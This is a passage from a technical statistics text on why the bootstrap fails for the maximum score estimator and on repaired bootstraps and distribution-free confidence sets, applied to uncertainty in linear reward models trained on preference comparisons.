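*On the Bootstrap of the Maximum Score Estimator* (Abrevaya and Huang, 2005) first showed that the bootstrap does not consistently estimate the limit distribution of the maximum score estimator. Its theory also applies to other estimators with a cube-root rate. Kosorok (2008), in *Bootstrapping the Grenander estimator*, credits Abrevaya and Huang with observing the failure but says they did not prove it rigorously. He gives a short proof for a related estimator, and its central idea carries over.

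If the bootstrap worked, the refit's error θ̂* − θ̂ would have the same distribution as the original error θ̂ − θ₀, whatever the dataset. The two errors would then be independent in the limit, so their sum, θ̂* − θ₀, would have twice the variance of the original error.

We can also compute the variance of that sum directly. The refit θ̂* maximizes the population's parabola plus two independent noise terms, one from the original sampling and one from the resampling, which together act like one term with twice the variance. Rescaling s shows that doubling the variance of this kind of noise multiplies the peak's distance from the truth by 2^(1/3), and so multiplies its variance by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, which contradicts the factor of 2. For linear noise the peak is at g/H, so doubling the variance of g doubles the variance of the peak, and there is no contradiction.

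If the refits vary around θ̂ about as much as θ̂ varies around θ₀, a total of 1.59 instead of 2 implies a correlation of about −0.2 between the two errors, so when the estimate is too high, the refits tend to fall below it, towards the truth. The bootstrap interval from θ̂ − b to θ̂ − a reverses the direction of the refits' errors, so it extends further on the side away from the truth.

Kosorok's estimator is the Grenander estimator, which fits a probability density known to be decreasing. Its error also shrinks at the cube-root rate and follows a scaled Chernoff distribution. Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe (2010), in *Inconsistency of bootstrap*, reach the stronger conclusion that its bootstrap distribution does not converge at all. Any limit would have to be the same regardless of the sample drawn. But when they grew two simulated datasets from 500 to 10,000 observations, an upper percentile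 of the bootstrap distribution stayed below the correct value in one and above it in the other.

Their argument falls slightly short of a proof because one step relies on simulation. They show that a bootstrap that draws new data from the fitted decreasing density has a limit only if the refit's error is independent of the original error. In 10,000 simulated draws, the two errors had a correlation of −0.30. The failure of this version surprised them because the fitted distribution has a density. However, that density is a step function, and they found that resampling from a suitably smoothed version restores consistency.

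These findings cast doubt on Abrevaya and Huang's suggestion that, for some estimators of a single parameter, a simple correction could make the bootstrap usable for inference despite its inconsistency. A fixed correction makes sense if the bootstrap distribution converges to a wrong but stable limit. Seijo and Sen argue that it has no limit for maximum score either, and that this contradicts the theorem behind the proposal. Their evidence for maximum score comes from simulations, in which a bootstrap percentile continued to fluctuate erratically as five datasets grew from 2,000 to 30,000 observations.

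### How often the intervals miss

Cattaneo and colleagues measured the damage in a maximum score problem with one unknown weight. In their simulation, a person chooses the first option when

x₁ + θ₀x₂ + u ≥ 0

The two features, x₁ and x₂, are independent and normal with means 0 and 1 and variance 1. The true θ₀ is 1. The error u has median zero and follows one of three distributions. The first is logistic with variance ½, and the second is Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. The third multiplies a logistic error by a factor proportional to (1 + v²)², where v = x₁ + x₂ is the true score, so choices are least noisy near a tie.

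They drew 2,000 samples of 1,000 observations from each distribution. From each sample they drew 2,000 resamples, refitted the estimator to each resample, and constructed a 95% interval. The 2017 version reported another run of the same experiment.

| Distribution of u | Coverage, 2020 | Average length, 2020 | Coverage, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 62.5% | 0.472 | 63.9% |
| Student's t | 64.7% | 0.475 | 64.5% |
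| Logistic, noisier away from ties | 65.4% | 0.243 | 64.0% |

With 2,000 samples, each coverage figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the two runs agree. Coverage hardly differs across the three distributions. The intervals miss the true value about 36% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The bootstrap intervals have about the right length on average. For logistic errors, one can compute c and H, and the limit distribution then implies that a correct 95% interval has a length of about 0.48. The bootstrap intervals average 0.472. However, their position is wrong, and so is the way their length varies from sample to sample. Multiplying every interval by a constant could raise coverage but would fix neither problem.

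In Seijo and Sen's simulations, more data made nominal 95% intervals shorter but did not bring their coverage close to 95%. They estimated a direction in two dimensions from features spread evenly over a square, and simulated 1,000 samples at each of six sample sizes. With normal errors, coverage was 68% at n = 100, 75% at n = 500 and 71% at n = 5,000, while the average interval length fell from 0.91 to 0.13 over the same range. With Student's t errors, coverage was between 66% and 74% and again showed no sign of approaching 95%.

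The bootstrap fails less badly for the Grenander estimator. For exponential data, Sen and colleagues found coverage of 75% at n = 50 and 83% at n = 500. For the positive half of a normal distribution, they found 76% and 79%. The severity of the failure therefore depends on the problem, and a developer cannot take a correction factor from a published simulation.

### Ensembles trained on resampled comparisons

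Developers often measure a reward model's uncertainty by training several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and trusting a response's score less when the models disagree. If they train each model on its own resample of the comparisons, the ensemble is an ordinary bootstrap with few refits, so it also fails with the 0-1 loss.

Routine checks would probably not reveal this, because the members' disagreement still shrinks at the correct cube-root rate as the dataset grows, and it is about the right size on average. But for any particular dataset, the disagreement depends on chance features of the sample near the fitted direction, and their effect does not average out as more comparisons are added.

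In the one-weight simulation, suppose the interval for θ runs from 1.05 to 1.52, which excludes the true value of 1. Consider a pair whose feature differences are x₁ = −1.03 and x₂ = 1. The true score is −0.03, so the second response is slightly better. But the score is between 0.02 and 0.49 for every θ in the interval, so the developer would conclude with apparent confidence that the first response is better. Such mistakes occur on nearly tied pairs, so each one reduces true reward only slightly. However, a developer most needs the ensemble to indicate uncertainty on these pairs.

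Training more members does not help, because it only estimates the bootstrap distribution more precisely, and that distribution is wrong. The simulations that produced coverage of about 64% already used 2,000 refits per sample. Taking the range of the members' own scores, without reversing their errors around θ̂, would at least shift the interval towards the true value. Its coverage would still not be guaranteed, because the spread of the members would still depend on the random variation in one sample.

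These results may not closely describe a real reward model, because the theorems concern linear rewards with fixed features and estimates that come very close to the best possible accuracy. In practice, developers replace the jump in the 0-1 loss with a steep sigmoid, as Aouad and colleagues did. If the sigmoid is so steep that few comparisons fall on its slope, the refits should behave as they do under the 0-1 loss. A gentler slope could bring back the straight-line noise that the bootstrap needs. Random starting points and unfinished optimization also make ensemble members differ for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, and this extra disagreement could hide the problem or partly offset it.

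Training the ensemble with the Bradley–Terry loss instead makes the bootstrap valid for a linear reward under the usual conditions, but it brings back the bias that loss has when annotators want different things.

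## Repairing the bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap fails because each refit is based on the rough accuracy curve of one sample instead of the population's smooth parabola. Some repairs restore the parabola explicitly, while others change the resampled data so that the roughness no longer matters.

### Putting the parabola back

Cattaneo and colleagues' reshaped bootstrap draws the same resamples as the ordinary one but changes the function that each refit maximizes. As before, M_n(θ) is the accuracy of θ on the data, M*_n(θ) is its accuracy on a resample, and H is the curvature of the population accuracy at its peak.

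1. Fit the model to the n comparisons to obtain θ̂.
2. Estimate H from the same comparisons. Call the estimate Ĥ.
3. Draw n comparisons from the dataset at random, with replacement.
4. Find the θ̃* that maximizes M*_n(θ) − M_n(θ) − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀĤ(θ − θ̂).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, keeping θ̂ and Ĥ fixed, and record each difference θ̃* − θ̂.
6. Take the percentiles a and b of these differences and form the interval from θ̂ − b to θ̂ − a, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

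The average of M*_n over resamples is M_n, so subtracting M_n removes the sample's rough curve and leaves only the resampling noise, which the standard bootstrap already reproduced correctly. The last term adds a parabola that peaks at θ̂. If Ĥ converges to H, the distribution of the recorded differences converges to that of the true error.

In step 4, a comparison that appears N times in the resample enters M*_n − M_n with weight N − 1. The 37% of comparisons that the resample misses have weight −1, so predicting them wrongly improves the refit's objective. Another 37% appear exactly once and drop out. The difference is close to pure noise, and only the parabola keeps the refit near θ̂.

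The procedure never uses the cube-root rate, and for a smooth loss it agrees with the ordinary bootstrap in large samples. This is convenient when a steep sigmoid replaces the 0-1 loss and it is unclear whether the smooth or the cube-root theory applies.

### Estimating the curvature

The matrix H is the only new quantity to estimate, and errors in the estimate directly affect the interval. With one unknown weight, the length of the interval is proportional to H^(−2/3), so an estimate 20% too high shortens the interval by about 11%, and one 20% too low lengthens it by about 16%.

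The accuracy curve near its peak contains little information about H. In the one-weight simulation with logistic errors, described in connection with the ordinary bootstrap, H is about 0.21. With 1,000 comparisons, a weight that is wrong by 0.1 reduces the number of correct predictions by about one on average, while chance changes it by about four. Estimating H therefore requires accuracy values further from the peak, where the parabola approximates the curve less well.

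One estimator smooths the jump. Let yᵢ be 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 otherwise, and let sᵢ = x₁ᵢ + x₂ᵢ · θ̂ be the fitted score difference. With a bell-shaped curve K and a bandwidth h, the kernel plug-in estimator is

Ĥ = −(1/(nh²)) · Σ yᵢ K′(sᵢ/h) x₂ᵢx₂ᵢᵀ

The slope K′ is positive below a tie and negative above it, so the sum measures how quickly the majority switches from one option to the other as the score difference passes through zero. Only comparisons within roughly h of a tie contribute. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020), in the *Supplement to "Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics"*, prove that Ĥ converges to H if h shrinks to zero slowly enough that nh³ grows without limit. The bias is of order h² and the noise is of order 1/√(nh³), so the best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/7) and the error in Ĥ is then of order n^(−2/7). Halving that error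 takes about 11 times as much data. To choose the constant in the bandwidth, Cattaneo et al. fit a probit model whose error variance depends on the features, and compute the bandwidth that would be best if that model were true.

The other estimator needs nothing but accuracy figures. For one weight and a step ε, the numerical derivative is

Ĥ = [2M_n(θ̂) − M_n(θ̂ + 2ε) − M_n(θ̂ − 2ε)] / (4ε²)

With several weights, each entry of Ĥ combines the accuracies at four points around θ̂ in the same way. The step must be much larger than the estimation error, or the formula would measure the sample's roughness instead of the population's curvature. In the simulation with logistic errors, the automatic rule gave an average step of 0.52, so the formula compared the accuracy at θ̂ with the accuracy at points more than 1 away on either side, even though the true weight was only 1.

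### Refitting on fewer comparisons

Older repairs keep the objective unchanged and use a smaller resample. Subsampling draws m of the n comparisons without replacement, and the m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m with replacement. In both, m must grow with n while m/n shrinks to zero.

A refit on m comparisons has a typical error of order m^(−1/3), so refits with smaller m cover a wider stretch of the original accuracy curve. Over that distance, the population's accuracy falls parabolically by an amount of order m^(−2/3), and the roughness left over from the original sample is of order m^(−1/6) · n^(−1/2). The ratio of the roughness to the fall is √(m/n). In the ordinary bootstrap, m equals n, so the roughness is as large as the fall however much data there is. When m/n goes to zero, the roughness becomes negligible, and the original accuracy curve is close to the population's parabola over the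 range the refits cover.

The refits' errors are then too large by a factor of (n/m)^(1/3), and one has to scale them down before constructing an interval:

from θ̂ − (m/n)^(1/3) · b to θ̂ − (m/n)^(1/3) · a

Unlike the reshaped bootstrap, this requires knowing the rate. It also requires choosing m. With 1,000 comparisons, a resample of 252 still leaves the roughness half the size of the parabola. A resample of 32 reduces it to 18%, but an estimate from 32 comparisons may not behave much like its large-sample limit. Seijo and Sen warn that the reliability of both methods depends crucially on m, which is difficult to choose properly.

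### Resampling from a smooth population

Seijo and Sen propose three alternatives, which they later published in revised form with Rohit Patra. The idea is to build an artificial population whose accuracy curve is smooth and peaks exactly at the fitted direction, and to draw the bootstrap data from that. Their smooth bootstrap works as follows:

1. Estimate a smooth density for the features.
2. Estimate the probability of choosing the first option as a smooth function of the features.
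3. Wherever this function disagrees with the fitted direction about which option the majority prefers, replace its value with one half.
4. Draw n new feature vectors from the density and a label for each from the corrected function, and refit.

Step 3 makes the fitted direction the true direction in the artificial population, so the refits' errors around it mimic the original estimator's error around the actual true direction. The other two methods skip step 1. One keeps the observed features and simulates only new labels, while the other resamples the features from the data before simulating labels.

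Seijo and Sen prove that all three are consistent. In their simulations the smooth bootstrap did best, and the other two did at least as well as the best m-out-of-n bootstrap while depending less on tuning.

Step 2 is the weakness because it requires the error in the estimated choice probabilities to shrink faster than n^(−1/3). For a function of d features with p derivatives, the best achievable rate is n^(−p/(2p + d)), which is fast enough only if p is larger than d. This is a mild requirement with two features, but the sign estimator's experiment has 2,880. The choice probabilities would need more than 2,880 derivatives, so the guarantee isn't useful for any realistic dataset.

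### Coverage and length

Cattaneo and colleagues compared their method with the m-out-of-n bootstrap on the simulated samples where the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true value about 64% of the time. The two reshaped versions below choose their bandwidth or step from the data. Each cell gives results for logistic errors, Student's t errors, and logistic errors that are noisier away from ties.

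| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaped, kernel plug-in | 94.0%, 94.6%, 95.7% | 0.51, 0.52, 0.28 |
| Reshaped, numerical derivative | 87.6%, 88.2%, 94.7% | 0.41, 0.42, 0.27 |
| m-out-of-n, m = n^(1/2) = 32 | 99.7%, 99.8%, 100% | 1.70, 1.75, 1.89 |
| m-out-of-n, m = n^(2/3) = 100 | 97.8%, 98.3%, 98.9% | 1.19, 1.22, 0.72 |
| m-out-of-n, m = n^(4/5) = 252 | 89.9%, 89.7%, 93.0% | 0.82, 0.84, 0.45 |

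The reshaped bootstrap works as intended with the kernel plug-in. For logistic errors, its intervals cover the true value 94% of the time and are on average only 8% longer than those of the ordinary bootstrap. Coverage improves almost entirely because the intervals are better placed, since their length was already about right.

Coverage is fairly insensitive to the bandwidth. In the 2017 version by Cattaneo and colleagues, varying the bandwidth from 70% to 130% of its best value kept coverage between 94% and 96% for the first two error distributions and between 90% and 97% for the third. The numerical derivative is less dependable. For logistic errors, its intervals have an average length of 0.41, compared with about 0.48 under the limit distribution. Overestimating H would make the intervals too short in this way. Cattaneo and colleagues suspect that 1,000 comparisons are too few for the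 numerical derivative.

The m-out-of-n figures look poor, but the published intervals may not have been scaled. After the correct scaling, the length should hardly depend on m. The reported lengths instead fall as m grows, at nearly the rate at which the refits' raw errors would. Multiplying the three lengths for logistic errors by (m/n)^(1/3) gives 0.54, 0.55 and 0.52, all close to the correct 0.48. The estimator might also behave very differently in small samples, which could explain the pattern. If the intervals were not scaled, the table understates how well the m-out-of-n bootstrap can do. The evidence for the reshaped bootstrap would still stand, since it rests on that method's own coverage.

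### Why the limit must be continuous

All these methods approximate the limit distribution and use its percentiles to construct intervals. For the intervals to have 95% coverage, the limit distribution must not give any single value positive probability. Suppose that, in the limit, the error in one weight had a 3% chance of exactly equalling the 97.5th percentile. A tiny mistake in the estimated percentile would then determine whether the interval covered those cases, and coverage could be wrong by 3 percentage points however large the sample.

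With one unknown weight, the limit is a multiple of Chernoff's distribution, which is continuous. With several weights, continuity was an open question until Cattaneo, Cox and colleagues (2025) proved it for maximum score in *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the arg max*. Showing that no single point has positive probability would not have been enough, because a two-dimensional distribution can satisfy that condition and still put, say, 3% of its probability on a line where one weight is fixed.

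The proof uses the Cameron–Martin theorem, which gives conditions under which adding a fixed curve to a Gaussian process does not change which events have probability zero. The parabola meets these conditions within any bounded region, so one can remove it. The remaining noise behaves the same way around every point. Roughly speaking, if one line had positive probability, so would a continuum of parallel lines, and their probabilities would add up to more than one. The result fills a gap in the justification of the reshaped bootstrap and, with small changes, of subsampling and the smooth bootstrap.

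### Repeated annotators and prompts

So far we have assumed that comparisons are independent. In real preference data, one annotator labels many pairs and one prompt appears in many comparisons, so labels that share an annotator or a prompt tend to err in the same direction.

In *Maximum Score and Non-Smooth M-Estimators with Multiway Dependence*, Chiang and Rafi (2026) study this for a table with about n rows and n columns. In their example, the rows are consumers, the columns are products, and each cell records whether that consumer buys that product. For preference data, the rows would be annotators and the columns would be prompts. Each row, each column and each cell has its own independent source of randomness.

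The error of the maximum score estimator then has two parts. The first comes from which annotators and prompts are sampled. Accuracy averaged over everything one annotator might label is a smooth function of θ, because the features vary from one comparison to the next. This part of the noise is therefore approximately linear in θ near θ₀, which gives a normal limit and an error of order n^(−1/2). The second part comes from the individual cells, where the noise is not smoothed. It has the usual cube-root form, so with n² cells it is of order n^(−2/3).

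The normal part is larger than the cube-root part, but only by a factor of n^(1/6). With 1,000 annotators and 1,000 prompts, the cube-root part is still about 32% as large, ignoring constants. Reducing that to 10% would take a million annotators and a million prompts. Treating the million labels from the 1,000-by-1,000 design as independent would suggest an error of order 0.01 when the actual error is of order 0.03, so the reported intervals would be about three times too short.

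Under dependence, the 0-1 loss also no longer has a slower rate than smooth losses such as probit's, which have an error of order n^(−1/2) in the same table. The exception is a population in which knowing the annotator or the prompt does not help predict how tied pairs will turn out. The normal part then vanishes, and the estimator behaves as if all n² cells were independent. Annotators with different preferences do not meet this condition, because each of them tends to favor one response in pairs that are tied on average.

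For their table, Chiang and Rafi adapt the reshaped bootstrap by giving random weights to whole rows and columns instead of redrawing single cells. This reproduces the normal part correctly. But each cell receives randomness from both its row and its column, which doubles the variance of the cell-level noise and makes the cube-root part too large by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The resulting intervals are conservative. They recommend the symmetric interval θ̂ ± q, where q is the 95th percentile of the refits' absolute errors, and prove under their conditions that its coverage for a single weight is at least 95% in large samples. When only the cube-root part is present, coverage is nearly 99%.

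Halving Ĥ in the objective and then halving the recorded errors removes the inflation. Chiang and Rafi advise against this because the extra width also compensates for other errors that matter in moderate-sized samples.

Preference data rarely look like this table, in which every annotator labels something for every prompt. If 4,000 annotators label five pairs each from a list of 44,000, they fill about 0.01% of the cells. In a rough calculation with A annotators who label k comparisons each, the annotators contribute an error of order A^(−1/2) and the individual comparisons contribute one of order (Ak)^(−1/3). The annotator error is larger only if k exceeds √A, which is about 63 for 4,000 annotators. At five labels each, the comparison error therefore dominates, and the theory for independent comparisons should be a fair guide. Redrawing whole annotators in step 3 of the reshaped bootstrap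 would still be a sensible precaution.

The opposite case is a small team of contractors. If 40 people label 5,000 comparisons each, the annotators contribute uncertainty of order 0.16 and the comparisons contribute uncertainty of order 0.02. Nearly all the uncertainty then comes from having only 40 people, which may be too few for a large-sample theorem to be reliable.

The theory for the cube-root part also requires the features to vary continuously once the annotator and the prompt are fixed. This may hold approximately if the developer samples new responses for each annotator, but it fails if the columns are a fixed list of response pairs, because each pair determines its features.

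### At the size of a language model

For a reward model with 2,880 features, H has about 4.1 million distinct entries. Computing them is feasible, but estimating them accurately enough is harder. Suppose the features are scaled so that H is the identity matrix, and each entry of Ĥ has an independent error of 0.03, which is about n^(−2/7) for 200,000 comparisons. The errors would shift some eigenvalues by about 2 × 0.03 × √2,879, or 3.2, when the true eigenvalues all equal 1. Some directions would then have negative estimated curvature. Along these, the added parabola opens upwards, and the refits diverge from θ̂. With a single weight, Chiang and Rafi handle a negative estimate by doubling the step and trying again, but with thousands of directions, some estimates would probably remain negative.

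A developer could first reduce the features to, say, ten combinations. That leaves nine unknown weights and 45 entries in H, which 200,000 comparisons are enough to estimate. The interval would then describe the best direction within those ten combinations, but would omit the error from discarding the rest.

Subsampling does not require H, but the subsamples would be too small here. To reduce the leftover roughness to 10% of the parabola, the subsample size m must be n/100, or 2,000 of 200,000 comparisons. A linear reward with 2,880 features can usually fit any 2,000 labels perfectly, with weights pointing in many different directions, so the spread of the refits would not measure the error of the full fit.

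Each refit is also a hard optimization problem. The theorem for the reshaped bootstrap requires each refit's shortfall from the best possible value to be small compared with n^(−2/3). With 200,000 comparisons, the shortfall must be far less than 58 correct predictions. Training with a gradually steeper sigmoid does not guarantee this accuracy, and the developer would have to repeat the training a thousand times or more.

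Even with perfect optimization, the number of features would remain a problem. The theorems hold that number fixed and let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the estimate ends up close enough to the peak for the parabola to be accurate. In the sign estimator's experiment, the estimate was still 41.6 degrees from the true direction after 200,000 comparisons, and there is no reason to expect a parabola fitted at the peak to describe the accuracy curve that far away. The main simulations of Cattaneo and colleagues and of Chiang and Rafi do not test this, because both estimate a single unknown number.

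## Confidence sets that need no limit distribution

The reshaped bootstrap and subsampling both approximate the distribution of the estimator's error, which is impractical with thousands of features. Another approach tests each candidate direction by checking whether it predicts significantly worse than a direction fitted on other data. The true direction θ₀ has the lowest expected loss, so it should rarely fail this test.

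### Testing every candidate against one fit

Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, turn this idea into a confidence set for the minimizer of almost any expected loss:

1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves.
2. Fit a reward model to the first half by any method. Call the result θ̂₁.
3. For a candidate θ, take each of the n₂ comparisons in the second half and subtract the loss of θ̂₁ from the loss of θ. Compute the average D and the standard deviation σ̂ of these differences.
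4. Keep θ in the set if D ≤ 1.645 · σ̂/√n₂.

The factor 1.645, the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution, gives a 95% set. Step 4 measures a difference in units of its estimated standard error, which is called studentization.

Given the first half of the data, the fit θ̂₁ is a fixed direction, chosen without using the second half. Since θ₀ minimizes the expected loss, its loss differences from θ̂₁ on the second half are independent with a mean of zero or less. By the central limit theorem, their average is approximately normal, so it exceeds zero by more than 1.645 standard errors, which would exclude θ₀ from the set, at most about 5% of the time.

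This argument holds for any number of features. The set may contain infinitely many directions, but coverage depends only on whether θ₀ is among them, and checking θ₀ involves a single average. The argument also holds however slowly θ̂₁ converges, and even if it doesn't converge.

The worse θ̂₁ predicts, the larger the margin by which θ₀ outperforms it. If the expected margin is Δ standard errors, the probability that the set excludes θ₀ is approximately 1 − Φ(1.645 + Δ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 5% when Δ is 0 and 0.4% when Δ is 1. A poor first fit makes the set wider, because many other directions also outperform it, but it does not reduce coverage. A developer could therefore use the Bradley–Terry fit as θ̂₁, despite its bias, and still get a valid set for the direction that minimizes the 0-1 loss. The set would eventually stop shrinking, since any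 direction that predicts as well as the biased fit tends to stay in the set.

With the 0-1 loss, θ and θ̂₁ have different losses only on the pairs they rank differently. Let m be the number of such pairs in the second half, and let w be the number that θ̂₁ gets right minus the number that θ gets right. The rule becomes

keep θ if w ≤ 1.645 · √(m − w²/n₂)

With n₂ = 100,000 and m = 8,000, θ stays in the set if it is right on at least 3,927 of the 8,000 pairs.

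The normal approximation breaks down if the first fit is so good that θ̂₁ and θ₀ disagree on only a handful of pairs. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla bound the error in coverage by a multiple of 1/√(n₂d), where d is the distance between θ̂₁ and θ₀. That quantity is roughly one over the square root of the number of disagreements. At the cube-root rate, the number of disagreements grows like n^(2/3), so the problem disappears in large samples. It can persist if there are few features and nearly every pair has a clear majority, or if the first part of the data is much larger than the second. For these cases, Takatsu and Kuchibhotla also give a wider tolerance, based on a concentration inequality, that guarantees coverage at any sample size. In the example, it raises the permitted shortfall from 147 correct predictions to about 250.

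A confidence set is called honest if its coverage holds uniformly over a stated class of populations. The usual guarantee is only that coverage approaches 95% for each population separately, which does not specify how much data each one needs. The set here is honest, and its guarantee does not require a unique minimizer. On a fixed list of pairs, where a range of directions has the lowest expected loss, each direction in that range has at least a 95% chance of being in the set.

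The two halves must be independent. If each annotator labels many pairs, the developer should keep all of an annotator's labels in the same half and treat that annotator's total loss difference as one observation.

### Rates and coverage for maximum score

How fast the set shrinks depends on how large the majority's lead is near a tie. Suppose that at a small distance t from a tie, the lead is of order t^γ. The cube-root rate assumes γ = 1. For general γ, the error of the maximum score estimator with d features and N comparisons is of order (d/N)^(1/(1 + 2γ)), up to a logarithmic factor. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla prove that the diameter of their set shrinks at the same rate if the error of the first fit does and if the lead is bounded both above and below by constant multiples of t^γ.

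| γ | Majority's lead near a tie | Error and diameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Grows steeply | (d/N)^(1/2) |
| 1 | Grows in proportion to the distance | (d/N)^(1/3) |
| 2 | Grows slowly | (d/N)^(1/5) |

The developer doesn't need to know γ, whereas subsampling requires the rate or an estimate of it.

Takatsu and Kuchibhotla tested 90% sets on simulated choices with normally distributed features. With two features and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, their sets covered the true direction about 90% of the time or more at all three values of γ, and came closest to 90% at γ = 2. Subsampling with an estimated rate did well at γ = 1/2 but fell far short as γ increased. The ordinary bootstrap had too little coverage throughout, in some cases below 60%. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the diameters of the new sets fell with N at slopes close to −1/2, −1/3 and −1/5. (The printed formula for the choice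 probabilities has an exponent of γ − 1, which would not produce these rates. The results fit an exponent of γ, so this is probably a misprint.)

The comparison may be a little unfair to subsampling, which used a single subsample size, N^(2/3), and only 200 refits. The experiment also provides less evidence about poor first fits than it seems to. Logistic regression, one of the two first fits, still converges to the right direction when the features are normal and the choice probabilities depend only on the true score, although Takatsu and Kuchibhotla describe it as inconsistent because the model is wrong.

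In the high-dimensional experiment, N was 200 and d ranged from 10 to 50. Computing the maximum score estimator was infeasible, so the first fits were a smoothed version of it and a penalized logistic regression. Coverage stayed above 90% and rose with d. The subsampling sets always covered the truth but were extremely wide, and the bootstrap failed at larger d. The diameters grew with d at roughly the predicted rates, though the match was less close than when N varied. High coverage alone does not make the sets useful, because with 50 features and 200 comparisons, (d/N)^(1/3) is 0.63 radians, or 36 degrees, before multiplying by any constant.

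### Six fits and their range

Without the tolerance in step 4, the set would still cover θ₀ at least half the time in large samples. The union of five such sets, each built from a separate part of the data, misses θ₀ only if all five do. The probability of that is at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

In *The HulC* (short for "hull-based confidence"), Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2021) apply similar arithmetic directly to estimates. To get an interval for one number, such as a single weight, they split the data into B groups, estimate the number from each group, and report the range from the smallest estimate to the largest.

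The interval misses the true value only if all B estimates are too high or all B are too low. If each estimate is equally likely to fall on either side, each of these events has probability (1/2)^B, so the total is

2 · (1/2)^B

The probability that the interval excludes the true value is 6.25% for B = 5 groups and 3.1% for B = 6, so a 95% interval needs six groups. To avoid the excess coverage, the full procedure uses five groups with probability 60% and six with probability 40%, which gives exactly 95% coverage.

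The method doesn't require a known variance, convergence rate or limit distribution, but the median bias must be small. Suppose each group's estimate falls on the likelier side of the true value with probability ½ + b. With B groups, the interval misses the true value with probability (½ − b)^B + (½ + b)^B. For six groups and b = 0.05 this is 3.6%, so a slight bias does little harm. A 95% interval needs seven groups when b is 0.1, nine when it is 0.2 and 29 when it is 0.4. Kuchibhotla and colleagues also offer an adaptive version that estimates the bias by subsampling, without knowing the convergence rate.

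For the sign estimator with few features, the bias should vanish in large samples. The noise in its limit distribution has the same covariance when the sign of every deviation is reversed, so each weight is equally likely to be too high or too low. Splitting the data also lengthens the intervals only modestly. For an estimator with a normal limit, they are typically about 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as Wald intervals, depending on the confidence level. The error grows less at the cube-root rate, where a group one sixth the size of the full sample has an error 1.8 times as large, compared with 2.4 times at the root-n rate. By a rough calculation from Chernoff's distribution, the six-group interval is then about 20% longer than the ideal one.

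With many features, normalizing the weight vector to length 1 creates a serious bias. An estimate 41.6 degrees from the truth, like the one in the sign estimator's experiment, has only 75% of its length along the true direction, and the rest is error. If that error points in a random direction among 2,880 features, a true weight of 0.30 comes out at about 0.22 on average, give or take 0.01. All six estimates would be too low, and the interval would be narrow and miss the true weight.

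### A guarantee for any sample size

Rosen and Ura (2020), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, use no large-sample approximation at all. They start from what the maximum score model implies about each observed pair: the response with the higher true score wins with probability at least one half. Each such statement is a moment inequality, a lower or upper bound on an expected value. In terms of preference data, their test of a candidate θ works as follows:

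1. Pick another direction v. Among the observed pairs, take those in which θ ranks the first response higher and v ranks the second higher. If θ is correct, the first response should win at least half of these on average.
2. Measure how far its wins fall short of half, in standard errors. Do the same for the pairs on which θ and v disagree the other way round, repeat for every v, and record the largest shortfall.
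3. Replace every choice by the toss of a fair coin, keeping the features as they are, and compute the largest shortfall again. Repeat this many times and find the 95th percentile.
4. Reject θ if the shortfall in the real data exceeds that percentile.

The confidence set contains every θ that the test does not reject. If θ is correct, real choices agree with its ranking at least as often as fair coin tosses would, so coin tosses are the worst case. Their distribution is known exactly, so coverage is at least 95% whether there are 50 comparisons or 50,000.

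The guarantee also holds when the data cannot determine a single direction. Rosen and Ura condition on the observed features and define a "finite sample identified set", which contains all the directions consistent with the true choice probabilities on the observed pairs. Their test does not distinguish between directions that rank every observed pair the same way, so it needs no continuously varying feature and works for a fixed list of response pairs.

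In return, the model has to hold on every pair. If no linear reward matches the majority everywhere, the test may reject every candidate and leave an empty set, which would at least show that the model is wrong. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's set is never empty, since it always contains θ̂₁, and it covers the best linear predictor even when that predictor sometimes disagrees with the majority.

The main obstacle is step 2. Only the rankings that v produces matter, but with n pairs and d features there can be as many as

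2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

different sets of rankings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 1,000 pairs this is 2,000 with two features, about a million with three, and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. Rosen and Ura's own simulations use two features.

The test remains valid if it checks only a shorter list of v, chosen without looking at the labels being tested, though it is then less able to reject wrong candidates. The list can even be a single direction θ̂₁ fitted to separate data. The test then takes the m disagreements between θ and θ̂₁, counts how many θ gets right, and compares that count with m tosses of a fair coin. This exact binomial test is almost the same as Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's rule for the 0-1 loss. If one accepts the assumption about majorities, their method therefore also needs no normal approximation, and a first fit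 that is too good does no harm.

### Which costs matter

| | Assumptions beyond independence | Width | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takatsu and Kuchibhotla | Enough disagreements between θ₀ and the first fit | Shrinks at the estimator's rate if the first fit does; very cautious with many features | One fit, then one pass over half the data per candidate |
| HulC, by Kuchibhotla and colleagues | Small median bias | About 1.2 times the ideal length at the cube-root rate | Five or six fits, for one number at a time |
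| Rosen and Ura | The majority follows the reward on every observed pair | Can include every direction that ranks the observed pairs correctly | A search over rankings for each candidate; practical for a few features |

For a reward model with thousands of features, only the first method keeps its guarantee and remains practical to compute. However, its set may be too large to be useful, may consist of separate pieces, and cannot be listed in full.

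The width of these sets is a problem. Putting the estimator's rate into the formula for Δ shows that Δ grows like the square root of the number of features, so as features are added, a nominal 95% set soon covers the truth almost every time. Suppose the first fit ranks 8.2% of pairs differently from θ₀, as the sign estimator did, and the majority on those pairs averages 55%. Among 100,000 held-out comparisons, θ₀ then beats the first fit by about 820 correct predictions, or nine standard errors, although the rule would keep θ₀ even if it lost by 1.6 standard errors. Other directions that predict about as well as the first fit also tend to stay in the set. If features are spread evenly, these include directions just as far from θ₀ on the opposite side, so two members can be 83 degrees apart.

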